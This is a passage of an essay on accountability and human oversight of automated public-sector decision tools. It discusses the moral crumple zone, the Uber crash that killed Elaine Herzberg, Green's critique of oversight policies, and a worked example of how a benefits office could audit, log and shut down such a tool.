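The GDPR comes closest to requiring proof in one respect, because organisations must be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, such as keeping personal data accurate. But a bank could have fully accurate data and still have a loan officer who never notices a wrong score.

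Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar complaint about American rules for public bodies. He argues that they require a person to be technically able to intervene, but should also require that she be in a position to examine the decision properly. In his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a tool, and to keep monitoring for over-reliance after its launch.

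The planted errors described in the previous section would make such tests possible if agencies also counted how many correct recommendations their staff overruled.

Without evidence of this kind, an oversight rule can make a bad tool easier to adopt. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green's warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. They see a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which did not cover systems where a person played a role. A company could have benefited from saying its system had a "human in the loop" without saying what the person did.

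### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with complex automated systems can become a moral crumple zone. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb the force to protect the passengers. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the operator's expense.

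The operator can end up with the blame without anyone planning it. She is the last person who could have prevented the accident, and her mistake happens at a definite moment, often on camera. The decisions that made her mistake likely may have come from dozens of people over several years, none of whom was there. An investigator who asks who could have stopped the accident at the end will therefore usually name the operator.

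The AI Act's oversight duties fall on providers and deployers, so the overseer doesn't break Article 14 or 26 by missing an error. But she can still be personally responsible under criminal law, professional rules or her employment contract.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

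The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg, but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time discarded its record of how she had been moving |
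| 1.2 | The software recognised the danger and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The investigators concluded that if Vasquez had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

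Uber had made the outcome depend almost entirely on her attention. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried the car would brake hard for false alarms. They had also programmed it not to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent a collision, and relied on the driver instead. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The alert came too late for Vasquez to react, since people typically need a second or more and she had a fifth of a second.

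The company had also made her less likely to pay attention. In 2017 it stopped sending a second employee in each test car. It could check the video recordings of its drivers, but rarely did. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. They also criticised the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who watch a machine that usually works.

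Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced other consequences, including a settlement with members of Herzberg's family and the end of its tests in Arizona.

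The moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she could have watched the road. A driver who watches a screen instead has done something wrong, however badly her employer designed the job. But Uber had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

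A company that puts hundreds of people into such a job can predict that some will fail, though not which ones. Punishing one driver may make others more careful, but it doesn't shorten the software's delay or put a second person back in the car. Vasquez's guilt doesn't rule out Uber's responsibility for the design, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### Someone to address

Critics of oversight rules sometimes underrate how much a named person can help the people affected. SCHUFA told OQ that the lenders made the decisions, and a lender couldn't have told her how SCHUFA had calculated her score. If one official had been responsible for hearing and answering her complaint, neither company could simply have passed her on to the other.

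A person who hears complaints may also learn facts that the tool lacks. Suppose an unpaid debt in OQ's file belonged to somebody else with the same name. An employee who reviewed only the file would have the same wrong information as the software. OQ could point out the mistake in a complaint, and the employee could then check it. Reviewing contested decisions is therefore more promising than approving every decision, because it brings in private information and concentrates on cases where something may have gone wrong. However, many people never complain. If a tool wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of them appeal, 950 errors remain even if the reviewer corrects every one she sees.

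Lawmakers also have a practical reason to require training and authority rather than results. An inspector can quickly check whether an overseer has been trained and is allowed to reverse a decision. To measure how many errors she catches, he would need hundreds of cases with known answers, and even then he would learn little about very rare disasters. Training and authority are sensible minimum requirements, since an overseer who lacks either can't do the job. A clerk who can neither see how the score was calculated nor change the decision can reply to OQ's complaint but can't correct a mistake.

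## How can people stay accountable without deciding every case?

People can stay accountable for a tool that decides individual cases if they answer for the choices behind its decisions, check its results and correct its mistakes. The head of a tax office is accountable for thousands of bills she has never seen, and she can't fairly blame a clerk or a computer for a rule she chose.

### Six choices behind every decision

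Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims for housing support a month, and a tool checks each one against income records and calculates an award. Even if nobody reads a particular claim, people have already made six choices that affect it:

| Choice | Example | Who can answer for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | How much worse it is to underpay a family than to overpay one | The minister and the legislature |
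| Constraints | The tool may not use nationality | The head of the agency |
| Thresholds | How sure the tool must be before it pays without a person | The head of claims |
| Scope of use | New claims, but not fraud investigations | The head of the agency |
| Exceptions | Anyone leaving a women's refuge sees an officer | The head of claims |
| Shutdown | When to switch the tool off | The head of claims |

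The developer must also answer for whether the tool works as described, and an officer must answer for the claims she decides herself, but she makes none of these six choices. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule from earlier research that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An officer who may overrule the tool but has no time to read the claim has more authority than ability.

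An agency can check this before anything goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI programs that write software, recommends recording what information a person had when she decided, how she could intervene, and how long an intervention would still have worked. In the benefits office, that period may end when a landlord evicts the family.

### Green's argument against compulsory oversight

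Rules that require a person in every decision can draw attention away from these choices. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. They defer to wrong recommendations, overrule right ones and gain little from explanations. By treating people as a safeguard anyway, the policies make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for any harm from the leaders who chose the tools to the staff who use them.

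One of Green's examples is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling that judges could use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion was no evidence that it was.

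Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put such a system into use.

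How well the evidence supports the first part of Green's argument depends on the task. The argument fits most of the bail judges described earlier, but not the call workers in Allegheny County who noticed wrong scores, an exception Green mentions. Green supports the claim that oversight rules make bad tools respectable with examples of officials defending tools by pointing to human discretion. These examples don't show how many agencies would have given up their tools without that defence.

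Green also argues that perfect overseers wouldn't solve the whole problem. If people object to facial recognition because they don't want the police to track them, an overseer who catches every false match makes the tracking more effective.

### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify a tool before using it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the tool should have any role. The law should ban some uses outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given what is at stake:

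| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only people, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the tool, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before a tool came into use.

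In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to hold a public meeting and then get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. American federal agencies could instead invite public comments and take them into account when justifying their final decision, as they already do for new regulations.

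This would be expensive, and a small town can't run a series of experiments for every piece of software. Green would apply it only to decisions with high enough stakes, and notes that experiments with lay people are quick. Towns could also share results, although staff in different towns may use the same tool differently.

Review also takes time, and people may suffer while a good tool waits for approval. Green's default in doubtful cases is to let people decide alone, but nobody has to provide the same proof for the existing human process. Most of the bail judges would have failed such a test. Green rightly replies that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform its process in other ways, but the agency may not do so. A fairer report would compare people alone, the tool alone and the two together. A limited randomised trial, like the one with social workers in Colorado, can collect this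 evidence while half of the families already get any benefit from the tool.

Public approval of a tool doesn't help a claimant whom it later underpays by mistake. She needs someone who can look at her claim. Green is wary of relying on such reviews because they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or can't afford to wait. These are good reasons to make appeals quick and simple and to look for errors that nobody reports, but not to abolish appeals. Green doesn't propose removing people altogether.

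### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
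- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the situation were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

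The benefits office can test its own tool in the same way. Staff take 200 old claims and change one fact in each, so that the claimant has just lost her job and her award should go up. Suppose the award rises in 120 claims but stays the same in the other 80, because the tool relies on income records that employers update only every three months. The tool then fails the tracking test for many people who have just lost their jobs, even if it decides 97% of all claims correctly.

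The result also depends on whose reasons the office considers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons and still miss the wider ones. The tool may clear claims within 14 days, as a manager wants, without helping families keep their homes, which was the legislature's aim.

For tracing, the office asks who understood the problem with the income records. Suppose only the developer knew that the records were up to three months old, and only the head of claims knew that an underpaid family could lose its home within weeks. The tool then fails this test too, even if an officer signed every award. If the developer tells the head of claims about the records, she can send everyone who reports a job loss to an officer. If she decides not to, she knows the risk and can answer for it.

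A person can be responsible for a mistake even if they were absent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, the person who approved a tool can be responsible for an underpayment it later causes.

Neither test shows that a system is good. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, people can have meaningful control over a system that pursues bad goals. A government that wanted to keep benefits from a minority could have a tool that tracked this aim faithfully and a minister who understood the tool perfectly.

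### Running the benefits office

The office has ten officers, who each have 120 hours a month for claims, or 1,200 hours in total. If they had to approve all 10,000 claims, they would have about seven minutes for each, but a proper decision takes 40. Suppose the tool instead pays 8,800 clear claims by itself and refers the other 1,200 to officers, including every claim it would refuse. The officers could then divide their time like this:

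| Work | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding referred claims | 1,200 | 40 | 800 |
| Auditing a random sample of automatic awards | 300 | 40 | 200 |
| Hearing appeals | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Deciding again a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Deciding test claims with known answers | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Discussing the results | | | 20 |

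The head of claims is the named person responsible for the system and can stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), written about companies that develop the most advanced AI, sets a useful standard for such claims of control: a named person, a date from which the arrangement applies, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has).

Without the tool, the officers could decide only 1,800 claims a month even if they dropped all their other work, and 8,200 families would have to wait. So the head of claims would hesitate to stop it, even for a serious fault. She can realistically stop it only if the office has a fallback, such as paying everyone a standard provisional amount until an officer reaches their claim. The office can test the fallback on an ordinary day, when 500 claims arrive, by having officers decide 90 and giving the other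 410 families the provisional payment.

For each claim, the office records the data the tool used, its recommendation, the final decision, who made it and the reason for any override. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) explains that public bodies need to be able to reconstruct decisions and attribute them to people and systems, and it lists the model version among the things to trace. If an update in May introduced a fault, the office needs the version number to find the families it underpaid. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also log the human decisions behind the system, such as who set the threshold and when.

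The 300 audited awards go into the same queue as the referred claims, so officers can't assume that every claim they see is doubtful. Officers record their own answer before they see the tool's. If the two differ, a second officer decides, since the first may be wrong. If the audit finds nine wrong awards, the error rate is 3%, give or take about 2 percentage points, or very roughly 90 to 440 wrong awards a month. A year of audits would narrow the margin to about 0.6 points. Officers must check the amount as well as the right to support, because a family that gets too little may never realise it.

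**Reviewer performance.** Each officer decides three test claims a month, or 36 a year. If she gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to rank officers fairly. The 360 test claims from the whole office give a margin of about 4 points, narrow enough to show whether the human check works. As with planted errors, the test should include some claims where the tool is right.

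A claimant who appeals can explain her case to an officer who hasn't seen the tool's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose officers refuse 700 claims a month, 120 people appeal and 48 of them win. *Who Can Say No?* calls the number of decisions changed after a challenge the best single measure of control, but this number leaves out people who never appeal. If six of the 60 unappealed refusals in the sample turn out to be wrong, about 58 of the 580 people who didn't appeal probably had a good case. The sample is small, so the true number could be much lower or higher, but the office has no other estimate.

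### What it is like to be the reviewer

These duties will work only if officers know which ones are theirs. In Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading, described in the first section, participants disagreed about who was responsible for a wrong grade. One insisted that somebody had to be, "and we can't say it is the AI". Some felt so responsible for every error that they would have finished checking in their free time.

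The kind of error participants looked for also affected how they felt. One concentrated on tests with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for AI mistakes that would have made students fail, and had a better experience than the others. The benefits office should therefore ask its officers to look for underpaid families as well as overpaid ones, which also gives a fairer picture of the tool's errors.

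When participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, because it tempted them to grade everything again, and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One group also separated finding errors from correcting them. In the benefits office, auditors would report an error rate and the head of claims would decide whether to change the threshold, without anyone having to sign 8,800 awards they hadn't read.

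But without a button for each case, the records may not show which cases a reviewer looked at. The office could solve this by logging which claims she opens, without asking her to approve them. Nobody has yet measured whether these designs helped the participants find more errors.

### Is a human decision worth some extra mistakes?

Some people want a person to make important decisions even if a tool would make fewer mistakes. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, one participant opposed using AI for any decision that affects benefits payments or claims. Another wanted decisions to involve people who understood someone's situation. The second participant also described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found something completely different in the summary. If she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might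 have received the wrong care. That example is about accuracy, though, so it would be less persuasive if the software improved.

Other reasons for human judgement would remain. One is dignity, because people can feel degraded when software reduces their lives to a score. Green cites research in which people felt this way, and Reuben Binns's philosophical argument that justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. Another is that people are owed an explanation, and an officer can say what persuaded her, listen to the reply and change her mind.

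Another reason is contestability, the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually concentrating on the professional who uses the tool. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person whose life is at stake can still understand, question and reshape the decision. A claimant who never learns why her claim failed can't do this, even if the officer handling it had a well-designed screen and plenty of time.

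But a wrong decision can be an indignity too. If officers made mistakes in 5% of the 8,800 clear claims and the tool in 3%, having officers decide would mean 176 more mistakes a month. A family that loses its home because an officer was tired may not feel more respected because a person decided. The reasons people give can also be misleading. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing about a stranger's crime are unlikely to have written that down as their reason. And two officers may treat identical claims differently, which is unfair to one of the families.

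Much depends on whether a person must make the first decision or only be available afterwards. When the decision is a calculation from someone's income, most claimants probably want the right amount quickly, and a person to talk to if it is wrong. An appeal can then provide reasons and a hearing without the 176 extra mistakes. The case for a human decision is much stronger when the office must judge what someone did, such as whether she gave up her last home without a good reason. Her explanation matters to that judgement, so she should be able to give it before she loses the money.

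This is why officers in the example decide every refusal, even though this may make decisions less accurate. If they are right 4 percentage points less often than the tool on the 1,200 referred claims, they will make 48 more mistakes a month than the tool would. The office can publish that figure, along with the number of those mistakes later corrected on appeal, when it asks the legislature to approve the system. Legislators may reasonably disagree about whether a hearing is worth that many mistakes, but they will know what they are choosing and can answer to voters for it.
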